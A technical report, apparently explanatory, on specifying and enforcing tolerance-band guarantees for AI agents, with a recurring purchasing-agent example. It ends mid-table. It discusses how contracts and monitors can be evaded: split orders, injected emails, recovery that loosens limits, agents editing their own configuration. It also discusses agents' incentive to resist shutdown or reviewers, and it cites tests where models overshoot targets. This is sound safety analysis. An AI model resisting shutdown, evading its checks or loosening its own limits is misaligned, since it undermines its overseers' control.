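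The convergence result also assumes that the environment eventually stops changing. In one game, the best option changed in round 10. A gate that retested its old notes found the new best option in 2.5 rounds on average, while a text-only gate did not detect the change within 20 rounds. The convergence proof restarts after each change. If a purchasing agent's prices, suppliers and colleagues change every month, its error will keep rising and falling back, and a tolerance band describes this better than a target of zero.

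### Rules that a program can enforce

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes another case in which an exact target is attainable. The parties write their rules in a formal language. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call follows the rules, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the trusted program can stay small if the agent finds the proofs.

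The proof has to cover every state that fits what the agent can see, and everything the tool might do from each of those states. Suppose the purchasing agent has committed €97,000 of a €100,000 budget and wants to place an order for €2,900, with a fee of up to €150. The total could reach €100,050, so there is no valid proof that the order stays within budget, and the Airlock blocks it even if the fee would have been €20.

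In an illustrative session, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The contract requires a recorded rating of at least 7, and the hotel has none. The agent requests a rating and receives a 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the client's passport to an unapproved address. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email.

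Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs, that the Airlock runs as designed, that its own actions between calls keep the rules, and that the models of the tools include everything that can happen during a call. For the rules to offer real-world protection, the Airlock's records must also remain true, the rules must capture what the parties want, and the agent must have no other way to act. None of these assumptions is about the agent's intentions, which makes them much easier to defend than a limit on a language model's errors.

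Getting the rules right is probably the hardest part. If the purchasing agent must pass any order above €5,000 to a person, it could split an €8,000 order in two without breaking any recorded rule. Some rules also depend on judgement. In the travel contract, a language model that both parties agreed on in advance rates the hotels, and its ratings count as true. The guarantee is exact only about the recorded rating, so the hotel may still be bad.

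The contract keeps the system inside a set of permitted states, which is the forward invariance of the previous section, rather than driving it to a single point. The Airlock still needs a margin because prices and deadlines change while the agent is thinking. If waiting one more period could break a rule, the Airlock has to fix the problem or end the contract before that happens.

### What it costs to force exactness

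Control engineers have a method that reaches zero error under disturbance, at least on paper. Sliding-mode control always pushes towards the target at full strength. Write x for the error, d for a disturbance of size at most D, and K for the strength of the correction:

x′ = −K sign(x) + d,

where sign(x) is 1 above the target and −1 below it. If K is greater than D, the error shrinks at a rate of at least K − D, so it reaches zero within a time |x(0)|/(K − D) whatever the disturbance does. To stay there, the controller must switch direction infinitely fast, so that its average push cancels d.

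Real controllers switch at a finite rate. Suppose the purchasing agent must hold the stock of printer paper at an exact level. Regular deliveries cover the forecast demand, and actual demand differs from the forecast by at most two boxes a day. Each day the agent either orders three extra boxes or sends three back. If a day starts just above the target, the agent sends back three boxes and demand may exceed the forecast by two, so the stock can end the day almost five boxes short. Deciding twice a day halves this error, but no finite number of daily decisions removes it, and the agent keeps ordering paper and sending it back.

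Engineers call this chattering. GlobalSpec's *Uniform Ultimate Boundedness*, a textbook extract, warns that rapid switching tends to set off fast vibrations in the controlled system, which can make the controller perform worse. The usual fix is a boundary layer, a zone around the target in which the correction is proportional to the error. If the zone extends three boxes to either side, the agent orders one extra box for each missing box and sends one back for each surplus box, up to three. Once the stock is inside the zone, it ends every day at most two boxes from the target. If demand stays two boxes above the forecast, the stock settles two boxes short and the agent orders two extra boxes every day.

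For a zone of half-width φ, the error in the continuous-time version ends up at no more than φD/K. This is the disturbance divided by the correction rate K/φ, the same form as the residual level ν/γ. According to the GlobalSpec extract, the system may now be only uniformly ultimately bounded, whereas the original controller made it asymptotically stable. The paper agent loses nothing by this, because it never had the exactness that infinitely fast switching would give. Its worst daily error falls from almost five boxes to two.

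The gate that Chen and colleagues propose has a similar problem when its test is noisy. In their experiments, a gate that ran a noisy test once accepted 28.4% of the changes that made things worse, and five runs per decision cut this to 6.8%. To be confident that a change helps, the gate must run the test n times on both the old notes and the new ones, and accept the change only if the measured improvement exceeds

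2√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance of an estimation error large enough to mislead the gate in that round. With δ = 0.05, recognising an improvement of 0.1 takes 877 runs on each version, and recognising one of 0.01 takes about 88,000. Exact convergence would need n to grow without limit.

Human review also gives diminishing returns. Raising the correction rate from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the residual level from 0.10 to 0.05. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 costs the same, if cost is proportional to the number of orders reviewed, but lowers the level only from 0.025 to 0.02.

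These costs are a good reason to use a band for stock levels or for anything that depends on noisy tests, but not to tolerate orders from unapproved suppliers. Checking a supplier's name against a list takes very little computation, and the result has no noise to average out.

### Agents that never have a reason to stop

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even a modest goal can lead an agent to use resources without limit. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even when it seems to have made them, the agent always serves its goal better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

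Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar point in the MIRI talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workshop. Soares imagined the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and picks actions with a high expected score. If the program puts the probability of a full cauldron at 99.9%, it will use any spare resources to raise it further.

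Suppose the paperclip agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it has miscounted, and each recount halves that chance. The first recount raises its expected score by 0.0005, the second by 0.00025, and so on. Every recount adds something, so it never stops. If each recount also subtracts 0.0001 from the score, it stops after three, because the fourth would add only 0.00006.

In this calculation, the agent stops because recounting is penalised, and widening the target would not make it stop. Bostrom considered a wider target, as John Danaher recounts in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An agent told to make between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips can never be quite sure that it has succeeded either. The argument is therefore an objection to maximising the probability of success, and gives no reason to prefer a band over an exact number. An agent given an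 exact goal with a deadline and a limit on effort would stop, while one given a broad goal without either might not.

The company could also set a threshold for certainty, so that the agent may stop once it is 95% sure. Bostrom replied that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95% in a way people would find reasonable. Danaher was undecided, because it is hard to say which far-fetched possibilities deserve weight when the agent is much more capable than people.

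A tolerance band also doesn't remove the incentive to avoid being switched off. Soares argued that a broom that can predict the effects of a shutdown has an incentive to prevent it, because a stopped broom is less likely to leave the cauldron full. The broom has the same incentive if its target is "between 90% and 100% full" instead of "full". A purchasing agent that maximised its chance of finishing the year inside its tolerance band would have a similar incentive to keep its reviewers from interfering.

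### Decision rules that limit the means

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to maximising. One is satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. Suppose the purchasing agent needs a plan with at least a 95% chance of delivering laptops by Friday. It could order from an approved supplier with stock, or order from five suppliers and cancel four orders at the last minute. If both plans pass the threshold, a satisficer may choose either.

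Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced as an error-tolerant alternative to maximisers, also limits how an agent pursues its goal. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the orders experienced human buyers would place, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected amount of any kind of harm is also at most 1/q times as large. If human buyers place a ruinous order once in 10,000 orders, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 places one at most once in 1,000.

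That bound applies to a single decision. If a loss requires two particular orders and the agent quantilizes each separately, the factor can be 10 × 10 = 100, and it grows with each further order required. This is a serious weakness for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. The method also needs a base distribution that is already safe enough, and how to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

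*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that aims directly for a band. The user sets an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable totals for several quantities at once. One of the paper's examples is buying ten apples or oranges in any mixture for at most €1 each. At each step the algorithm works out which expected totals are still reachable, chooses an action, and sets a new aspiration for the remaining steps so that the overall expected total stays within the original range. Many actions usually meet this requirement, so the algorithm can choose among them using separate safety criteria that favour cautious behaviour.

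The guarantee covers only the average. An agent with an aspiration of ten pieces of fruit can satisfy the guarantee by buying none half the time and twenty the other half, even though it never buys ten. The algorithm also needs a complete model of the possible actions and their consequences, which nobody has for a purchasing agent that reads email and negotiates with suppliers.

A quantilizer's mild behaviour comes from its base distribution, and an aspiration-based agent's comes from its safety criteria, rather than from the band itself. Many actions satisfy a band, so the agent can choose a mild one, but the designer still has to supply the preference for mild actions.

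### Tests of homeostasis in language models

Unlike Soares's broom, language-model agents do not explicitly compute expected scores, so it is worth testing how they handle a target that they can overshoot. Living things have many such targets, such as body temperature, where both too much and too little do harm. Keeping these quantities near a set level is called homeostasis. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) proposed it as a subject for AI safety tests, which had largely neglected it.

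*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used simple text-based tests on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the homeostasis tests, a model had to keep one or two quantities near their targets despite random changes. At every step it received the current levels and a reward that fell if a quantity was too high or too low. Two other tests involved harvesting a resource that regrows and dividing effort between goals with diminishing returns. Each model did each test ten times, with 100 steps per run.

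Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often let one rise far above its target and failed to manage the other, although the two were independent. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was 301 units over the target for the second quantity when it began adding more at almost every step, first 15 units, then 20, then 25. Near the end it was adding over 300 at a time, and it finished 10,978 units over. In the published steps, the random changes were never larger than 7 units. In another trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps and then let one climb to 227 units over.

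The test with diminishing returns produced similar failures. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort fairly evenly at first, but by step 11 it was putting everything into one goal, and it did the same in the last steps. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped a lot but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that once the models had failed in this way, they usually did not recover, even though the conversation was still far from the length limit. The models behaved like a system that has left its region of attraction. They may have been imitating their own recent actions, or they may have fallen back on maximising a single goal. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

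The models are old and weak by current standards, and the paper presents selected failures without total scores, so it cannot show how often a current agent would fail. But it shows that stating a target and rewarding closeness to it at every step may not keep a model near that target. A company that writes a tolerance band into its agent's instructions should still expect to need external checks.

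### Which rules need a band

For the purchasing agent, the choice depends mainly on whether a program can check a rule before the agent acts.

| Rule | Can a program check it in advance? | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the annual budget | Yes, if prices and fees have known upper limits | Exact |
| Order only from approved suppliers | Yes | Exact |
| Pass large orders to a person | Yes for each order, but the agent could split one | Exact for each order, a band for suspected splitting |
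| Keep paper stock at the planned level | No, because demand varies after the order | Band |
| Keep accurate notes on suppliers | Only partly, and suppliers change | Band |
| Buy goods that are worth their price | No, this takes judgement | Band |

The deviation used so far is the share of open orders that break the budget or the supplier policy, which falls largely in the first two rows. A company with a reliable check before each order could hold this share at or near zero, so accepting a residual level of 0.10 would be a poor choice. Lasting disturbance rules out an exact target mainly for the last three rows, where the result depends on later events or on a judgement that no available test captures.

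The table leaves out how much harm a breach would do. If a criminal takes over an approved supplier's email account and sends a false invoice, the payment can pass every exact check. The company can't tolerate this fraud the way it tolerates two missing boxes of paper, even though it may be impossible for any program to recognise it in advance.

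## Ways to write a bounded-deviation guarantee

A program can enforce the budget and the supplier list exactly, so the tolerance band is for matters of judgement. From here on, the purchasing agent's deviation is the share of its open orders that an experienced buyer would send back because the price, quantity or quality is wrong. The residual level is still 0.10, and the band still ends at 0.15.

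"The deviation will stay below 0.15" is too vague to enforce, because it could allow the deviation to exceed 0.15 during the first month, in one week out of fifty, or in one year out of twenty.

### What a complete statement must fix

| Item | Symbol | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation measure | Dₜ | Share of open orders in week t that a buyer would send back |
| Conditions assumed | | Checks remove at least a fifth of the bad orders each week, and new ones add at most 0.025 |
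| Starting region | D₀ ≤ a | a = 0.5 |
| Settling time | T | 13 weeks |
| Bound | b | 0.15 |
| Probability | p | 1 under these conditions |
| Length of run | N | 52 weeks |

The settling time follows from the other entries. Under the stated conditions, Dₜ is at most 0.125 + 0.375 × 0.8ᵗ, which is 0.151 in week 12 and 0.146 in week 13.

The company can move some of the uncertainty from the conditions to the probability. If new error stays under 0.025 a week in 95% of years, the company can drop that cap from the conditions and promise the same bound with 95% probability.

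The deviation measure needs a rule for orders that reviewers can't grade. Suppose 100 orders are open, reviewers can grade 90, and 9 of those are bad. The deviation is 0.10 if the company leaves out the ungraded orders, 0.09 if it counts them as good, and 0.19 if it counts them as bad. Only the last figure is outside the band. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave out actions that their software could not evaluate. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) counts an undecided verdict as a failure for safety rules but leaves it out for quality rules.

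A measure that averages several quantities can also hide a broken limit. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a monitoring system whose overall health index is a weighted average of three safety margins. In one worked example, the fairness margin has fallen to −0.04, but the index is 0.634, and any value above zero looks healthy. The system therefore classifies the agent by its worst margin.

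The conditions need as much care, because strong enough conditions make a guarantee empty. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write each contract as an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. An agent satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. So if the company assumed that suppliers never send misleading emails, a single misleading email would release the agent from the contract, whatever it then bought. It would be better for the guarantee to require the agent to report any misleading email it receives before placing another order.

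Some conditions concern the agent itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues require a certificate of reliability to name the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents it covers, and the certificate doesn't apply to any others. If the provider replaces the model in June, a year-long guarantee ends in June unless someone renews it. This could happen often if Song is right that most changes affecting an agent's behaviour, such as retired models and revised policies, come from outside the team that runs it.

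### The main forms

After fixing these items, the company still has to choose the kind of limit. In the table, E is an average over many runs, P is a probability over runs, and the purchasing agent's limits apply from week 13 to week 52.

| Form | In symbols | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case after settling | Dₜ ≤ b for all t from T to N | The deviation is at most 0.15 in every week |
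| Average | E[Dₜ] ≤ b for each t from T to N | Averaged over many such agents, the deviation is at most 0.125 in each week |
| Each moment, with probability | P(Dₜ ≤ b) ≥ p for each t from T to N | In any given week, the chance of being inside the band is at least 95% |
| Whole run, with probability | P(Dₜ ≤ b for all t from T to N) ≥ p | The chance of having no week outside the band is at least 95% |
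| Recovery within k steps | If Dₜ > b, then Dₛ ≤ b for some s from t + 1 to min(t + k, N) | After any week outside the band, the agent is back inside within two weeks |
| Total over the run | D_T + … + D_N ≤ B | The weekly deviations add up to at most 5 |

The company can also attach a probability to the recovery bound or the total.

The worst-case bound requires a cap on the new error in every week, while the average bound only requires the new error to average 0.02. If the agent starts at 0.5, its expected deviation in week 13 is 0.10 + 0.8¹³ × 0.40, or 0.122, however much the new error varies around its average. But this average is a weak limit on any particular run. Even though the deviation cannot be negative, an average of 0.122 is compatible with a deviation of 0.60 in a fifth of all runs.

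A bound at each moment is also much weaker than it may sound. If the agent has a 95% chance of being inside the band in each of 40 weeks, it can spend an average of two of those weeks outside. If the weeks were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of staying inside for all 40. Without independence, the company can use the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several things going wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Here the sum is 40 × 0.05 = 2, which is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a 95% chance of staying inside for all 40 weeks this way, the agent needs a 99.875% chance of being inside the band in each week.

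The total is the natural form when harm adds up, as with money overpaid. In the simplest model, the deviations over the first N weeks, counting from week 0, add up to

NL + (D₀ − L)(1 − (1 − γ)ᴺ)/γ,

where L is the residual level. For an agent that starts at 0.5, this is about 7.2 after one year and 12.4 after two. An agent with any residual level above zero eventually exceeds every fixed total, even if it never leaves its band, so a limit on the total makes sense only for a run of stated length.

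Limits on single actions do not control the total either. Marín and Chaudhary describe an attack in which someone makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Each transfer is below the $5,000 that would require a second approval, but together they come to $24,000. A monitor has to keep a running sum to catch this. Xiao and colleagues built software that keeps such counters and can block a call before it runs if it would break a limit.

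The next table compares four hypothetical agents over weeks 13 to 52. The limits are the same as before, with a 95% probability attached to the recovery bound and the total.

| Deviation from week 13 | Worst case | Average | Each week | Whole run | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 every week | Meets | Fails (0.14) | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails (5.6) |
| 0.05, but 0.60 in a random 2% of weeks | Fails | Meets (0.061) | Meets (98%) | Fails (45%) | Meets (98%) | Meets |
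| 0.05 throughout in 95% of runs, 0.60 throughout in 5% | Fails | Meets (0.078) | Meets (95%) | Meets (95%) | Meets (95%) | Meets (95%) |
| 0.20 in odd weeks, 0.10 in even weeks | Fails | Fails (0.20 in odd weeks) | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails (6.0) |

The agent with random bad weeks is more likely to be inside the band in any given week than the agent that goes wrong in 5% of runs. But it has less than half the other agent's chance of a clean run, because its bad weeks are spread over many runs. The agent that goes wrong in 5% of runs meets every limit that involves a probability, even though most of its orders in those runs are bad from week 13 to the end of the year. A probability of 95% does not limit how bad the other 5% of runs can be, so a company that cares about those runs needs a separate limit for them.

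The agent that alternates between 0.20 and 0.10 meets only the recovery bound. It would still meet that bound if the odd weeks were at 1.00, with every open order bad. A recovery bound limits how long each excursion lasts, but not its size or frequency. With a three-week window, an agent could be outside the band for three weeks out of every four and still meet the bound.

### Hard and soft constraints

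*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines a whole-run bound on some rules with a recovery bound on others. One of the deviation scores described earlier comes from its sequel. A contract consists of preconditions that must hold at the start, hard and soft constraints on the agent's states and actions, and a recovery mechanism.

A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but the agent may break a soft constraint if it recovers within a set number of steps. Bhardwaj's examples of hard constraints include spending limits and a ban on revealing personal data, and the soft ones include a professional tone. The recovery mechanism applies only to soft constraints. When the agent breaks one, the mechanism supplies a short sequence of corrective actions, or hands the problem to a person if it has none for that situation.

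Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step t, and C_soft(t) the same share for soft constraints. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over N steps if, given that the preconditions hold at the start, it meets both of these conditions:

P[C_hard(t) = 1 for all t from 0 to N] ≥ p

P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, C_soft(s) ≥ 1 − δ for some s from t to min(t + k, N)] ≥ p

Here δ is the share of soft constraints the agent may break without having to recover, and k is the recovery window. If we define deviation as the share of soft constraints the agent is breaking, Dₜ = 1 − C_soft(t), then the second condition is a recovery bound with b = δ.

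The purchasing company could make it a hard constraint that the agent stays within budget, buys only from the supplier list and refers any order above €5,000. It might also write ten soft constraints, such as keeping paper stock within three boxes of the plan and paying at most 5% more than the best quote. It could then choose p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3 weeks.

At p = 0.95, the definition allows the agent to break hard constraints in up to 5% of runs. The two conditions have separate probabilities, so the agent might satisfy both in only 2p − 1 = 90% of runs. Bhardwaj recommends a p of at least 0.99 where safety is critical, which still allows breaches in up to 1% of runs. The same p is stricter per step in longer runs. If breaches are independent, p = 0.99 allows about one breach in 5,200 steps for a run of 52 steps, and about one in 199,000 for a run of 2,000. Song's contracts set different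 targets for different kinds of rule. In the template, an agent must pass every repeated trial of a safety rule, while the target for quality rules is 95%.

Because the soft condition applies to the overall score, the agent can break one of the ten soft constraints all year without having to recover, as long as it keeps the other nine. For example, it could overpay for every order. With only nine soft constraints, breaking one would lower the score to 0.89 and start the recovery window.

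The recovery window also has to serve as the settling time, because the soft condition applies from step 0 and an agent that starts outside the band must be inside it within k steps. An agent that starts at 0.5 would need a ten-week window, which would then apply to every later excursion. A separate settling time T avoids this problem. The window also stops at N, so an agent that leaves the band in the final step fails the condition whatever k is.

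Bhardwaj also gives both conditions in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about random processes:

P≥p [ G (C_hard = 1) ]

P≥p [ G (C_soft < 1 − δ ⇒ F≤k (C_soft ≥ 1 − δ)) ]

G means "at every step" and F≤k means "at some point within k steps". Existing programs can check such formulas if the agent can be approximated as a finite Markov decision process, a model with a fixed list of states and known probabilities of moving between them. The approximation is rough for an agent that reads free text and can meet situations nobody has listed.

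The deadline k makes the soft condition useful in practice. In the framework of Xiao and colleagues, a contract can require that a response follows a trigger eventually, with no deadline. The monitor can then declare a failure only when the session ends. If a purchasing agent runs for a year, its operator might not learn until December that it never corrected a mistake from January. With k = 3, the records show the failure within three weeks.

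The sequel contains a warning about the soft condition. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, some descriptions of the framework had replaced it with a standing limit:

maxₜ |C_soft(t) − 1| ≤ δ.

The standing limit is strictly stronger than the recovery condition. If the purchasing agent breaks five of its ten soft constraints for two weeks and then recovers, it satisfies the recovery condition with k = 3, but its score has fallen to 0.5, below the standing limit of 0.9. Setting k = 0 would bring the two much closer, because the agent would have no time to recover and would have to stay inside the band, though still only with probability p. A company that uses the recovery condition with δ = 0.1 therefore has no guarantee that the score will never fall below 0.9.

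### How far recovery extends a guarantee

Bhardwaj supports the use of recovery with a lemma. Let q be the probability that the agent complies at a given step, and r the probability that it recovers in time after a violation. If the steps are independent, the probability of complying at all N steps is qᴺ, which shrinks exponentially. The probability that the agent recovers from every violation is at least

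1 − N(1 − q)(1 − r).

The proof again uses the union bound. The chance of an unrecovered violation at each step is (1 − q)(1 − r), so the chance of at least one in N steps is at most N(1 − q)(1 − r). With q = 0.99 and r = 0.95, recovery raises the chance of completing 100 steps without an unrecovered violation from 37% to at least 95%.

Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay. That describes the bound, but not the probability itself. If unrecovered violations are independent from step to step, the exact probability is

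(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))ᴺ,

which is also exponential. The table uses the same q and r.

| Steps | No recovery | Lemma's lower bound | Exact, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 59% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 95.1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 75% | 77.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 60.6% |
| 2,000 | Almost 0 | 0 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | Almost 0 | 0 | 8.2% |

With recovery, the probability decays twenty times more slowly, taking about 1,390 steps to halve instead of 69, but it still tends to zero. Whether this matters depends on what counts as a step. A purchasing agent with weekly steps takes 52 in a year and has a 97% chance of recovering from every violation. If each order is a step and the agent places 40 a week, it reaches 2,000 steps in 50 weeks, and that chance falls to about 37%.

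To keep the lemma's bound at a chosen level p, the company needs

(1 − q)(1 − r) ≤ (1 − p)/N.

To meet a 95% target over 2,000 steps with q = 0.99, recovery has to succeed 99.75% of the time. If the run is twice as long, the company has to halve either the recovery failure rate or the violation rate.

Unlike the exact formula, the lemma's bound does not require the steps to be independent. The sequel proves the corresponding result for pipelines in which every agent must succeed, and the same mathematics applies to steps in a run. If we know only that each of 2,000 steps has a failure rate of 0.0005, the probability of a run without failures can be anything from 0 to 99.95%. It is 0 if every run contains exactly one failure, and 99.95% if one run in 2,000 fails at every step and the others never fail. For 100 steps, the range is 95% to 99.95%, so Bhardwaj's example still holds even if its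 independence assumption is wrong.

However, the bound depends on q and r being right throughout the run. Suppose the agent loses some instructions in a compaction halfway through 100 steps, and r falls from 0.95 to 0.5 for the second half. The bound then falls from 95% to 72.5%. Testers must also measure r on the agent's own mistakes rather than on errors they planted. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may miss the errors that the agent tends to make. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when two copies of one model worked in sequence, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Part of this overlap may have arisen because the second copy worked from the first one's output, so the figure does not directly measure how often a reviewer would miss an error.

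The lemma is also safe to use only for soft constraints. It defines q as the chance of satisfying "all relevant constraints", but the recovery mechanism does not apply to hard ones. If a tenth of the violations in the example break a hard constraint, the chance of breaking one is 0.001 per step. If steps are independent, the agent has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without breaking a hard constraint and a 14% chance of completing 2,000, however good its recovery is.

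For soft constraints, the guarantee weakens over longer runs partly because of the form chosen for it. The lemma counts a run as failed if the agent recovers late even once, even by one step. Suppose an agent inside the band leaves it with probability 0.01 at each step, and an agent outside returns with probability 0.95. In the long run it spends 0.01/(0.01 + 0.95), or about 1%, of its time outside, and its chance of being inside is about 99% at both step 100 and step 2,000. A company that can accept an occasional late recovery could therefore ask for a bound at each moment, which does not weaken as the run gets longer. Bhardwaj also models deviation as a continuous random process, which gives bounds of this kind.

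### Recovery that loosens the limits

Marín and Chaudhary object that recovery can undermine the guarantee it is supposed to protect. They take recovery in contracts like Bhardwaj's to mean that the system relaxes a threshold after it detects a violation. An attacker who can trigger this kind of recovery can make a badly behaved agent look safe.

Their system measures a safety margin as the gap between the limit and the measured value, divided by the limit. Suppose the purchasing agent's deviation is 0.18 and its limit is 0.15. The margin is (0.15 − 0.18)/0.15 = −0.2, so the agent is in violation. If the system "recovers" by raising the limit to 0.25, the margin becomes 0.28, although the orders are as bad as before.

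Marín and Chaudhary therefore require every automatic intervention to restrict the agent further or leave its limits as they are. They argue that wrongly blocking an action is easier to undo than wrongly allowing one. A person can review and reverse a decision to block a legitimate order, but money lost to a fraudulent payment may not be recoverable. They would accept Bhardwaj's contracts only if recovery meant stopping the agent, recording the failure and notifying a person.

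In Bhardwaj's definition, the recovery mechanism returns corrective actions, while p, δ and k are fixed parameters of the contract. The objection is sound against loosened thresholds, but recovery doesn't loosen them. If the purchasing agent gets a reminder and cancels its overpriced orders, its deviation falls from 0.18 to 0.12 and the limit stays at 0.15. The paper's recovery strategies range from changing the prompt and reducing the agent's autonomy to calling in a person and ending the session. The last two are close to what Marín and Chaudhary ask for.

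Some of the objection still applies. If an agent regains its autonomy automatically once its score improves, an attacker could have it behave well for a few steps and then use the restored autonomy. Marín and Chaudhary's proposed rule would let only a person restore it. The company also has to prevent the agent from changing the contract's limits, because an agent that can edit its own configuration could loosen a limit as a "corrective action".

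If limits may only tighten, repeated false alarms over a long run can make them impossible for the agent to meet. Suppose each false alarm makes the system tighten the band by 10%. After four false alarms, the limit has fallen from 0.15 to 0.098, which is below the agent's residual level of 0.10. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their system needs a person to correct excessive restriction. The system can learn thresholds slowly from past outcomes, but its scoring penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, which would tend to push the thresholds up. They have not yet measured how well the system works in practice.

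The difference between hard and soft constraints also matters when recovery changes the agent's behaviour but not its limits, because the agent can do harm before it recovers. An overpriced order that the supplier lets the company cancel can be a soft violation, but a payment that nobody can recall needs a hard constraint, checked before the payment is sent. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same distinction between denying an action before it runs and withholding its result afterwards. Only denying the action can enforce a limit on something irreversible, since hiding the payment confirmation from the agent would not bring the money back.

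## Random drift and rare large excursions

The company's worst-case bound assumes that new error never exceeds 0.025 a week. Any such cap limits the deviation. Suppose new error is either 0 or 0.04 each week, with equal probability. It still averages 0.02, so the residual level is still 0.10, and an agent that starts below 0.04/0.2 = 0.20 can never exceed that level. To climb from 0.10 to above 0.19, the agent needs eleven weeks of 0.04 error in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 2,048.

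Du and Chan assume that large errors in language models are improbable but still possible. If so, the agent can exceed any limit below 1, and the company can state only how often it does.

### The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck drift theorem

Bhardwaj models the deviation as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards a mean:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

The first term is the continuous-time version of the earlier recursion, with α in place of ν, and σ dW is random noise. W is Brownian motion, which Berglund (2021) constructs in *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations* as the limit of a random walk whose steps become smaller and more frequent. The change in W over a time t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t.

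For the purchasing agent, take α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 per week, and σ = 0.019. Without the pull, the deviation's standard deviation from noise alone would be 0.14 after one year and 0.27 after four, and would keep growing. With the pull, it levels off at 0.03.

Bhardwaj's theorem gives the general result. In the long run, the deviation follows a bell curve with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ), and for any margin η above zero,

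P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²).

The proof uses the squared distance from the mean as a Lyapunov function. Per unit of time, noise raises the average squared distance by σ² and correction lowers it by 2γ times its current value, so it settles at σ²/(2γ). Bhardwaj writes that a higher γ reduces the spread "quadratically", but under this formula doubling γ only halves the variance, which cuts the standard deviation by 29%.

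The tail bound applies only once the process has settled. An agent that starts at 0.5 has an average deviation of 0.13 after 13 weeks, and its chance of being above 0.22 is then about 40 times its long-run value. Bhardwaj acknowledges this limitation for short sessions.

### Where the theorem falls short

According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the design criterion is that γ must exceed α, because this keeps the mean below 1. But their score can't exceed 1, so neither can its mean, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.19, the purchasing agent would meet the criterion even though 95% of its orders would be bad.

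The bell curve also assigns some probability to negative deviations, which are impossible. Both papers call this probability negligible, and at a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03 it is only 0.04%. However, it grows as correction improves, so the model fits worst for the agents a company would most want. This happens because a higher γ lowers the mean faster than it lowers the standard deviation. If the company makes correction four times as strong, the mean falls to 0.025 and the standard deviation to 0.015, and the model puts 5% of its probability below zero.

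Bhardwaj also gives a more useful rule for choosing γ, which starts from a limit b and an accepted probability ε of being above it. For b = 0.15 and ε = 1%, the exact version requires γ to be at least 0.28 per week. The paper then offers a simpler approximation,

γ ≥ α/b + σ√(2 ln(1/ε))/(2b),

whose answer depends on the unit of time. It gives 0.33 per week if the company measures time in weeks, but the equivalent of 0.16 per week if it measures time in years. At 0.16, the agent would be above the limit 23% of the time instead of 1%. A company should use the exact version.

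The experimental support for the theorem is thin. Bhardwaj ran four models as financial advisers in 12-turn sessions and reports that the results confirm it. For GPT-5.2, the score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by turn 12, and the other models also got worse in the second half. A process with a constant pull that starts below its mean would instead rise fastest at first and then level off. Sessions without a contract had no score, so they could not be compared with sessions with a contract.

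In a separate experiment, Bhardwaj switched off the recovery mechanism. This should have lowered γ and raised the mean, but each of the four models had the same average score, to three decimal places, with the mechanism on or off. Such exact agreement is odd between separate runs of models that sample at random, and it makes the scores hard to interpret.

### From an average to a tail

Suppose the company can't accept a deviation above 0.22. The table shows what the company can conclude about the chance that the deviation is above that limit at a given moment. The first two rows use general inequalities that hold for any distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation.

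| What the company knows | Chance of being above 0.22 | Expected number in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is 0.10 | At most 45% | At most 45,000 |
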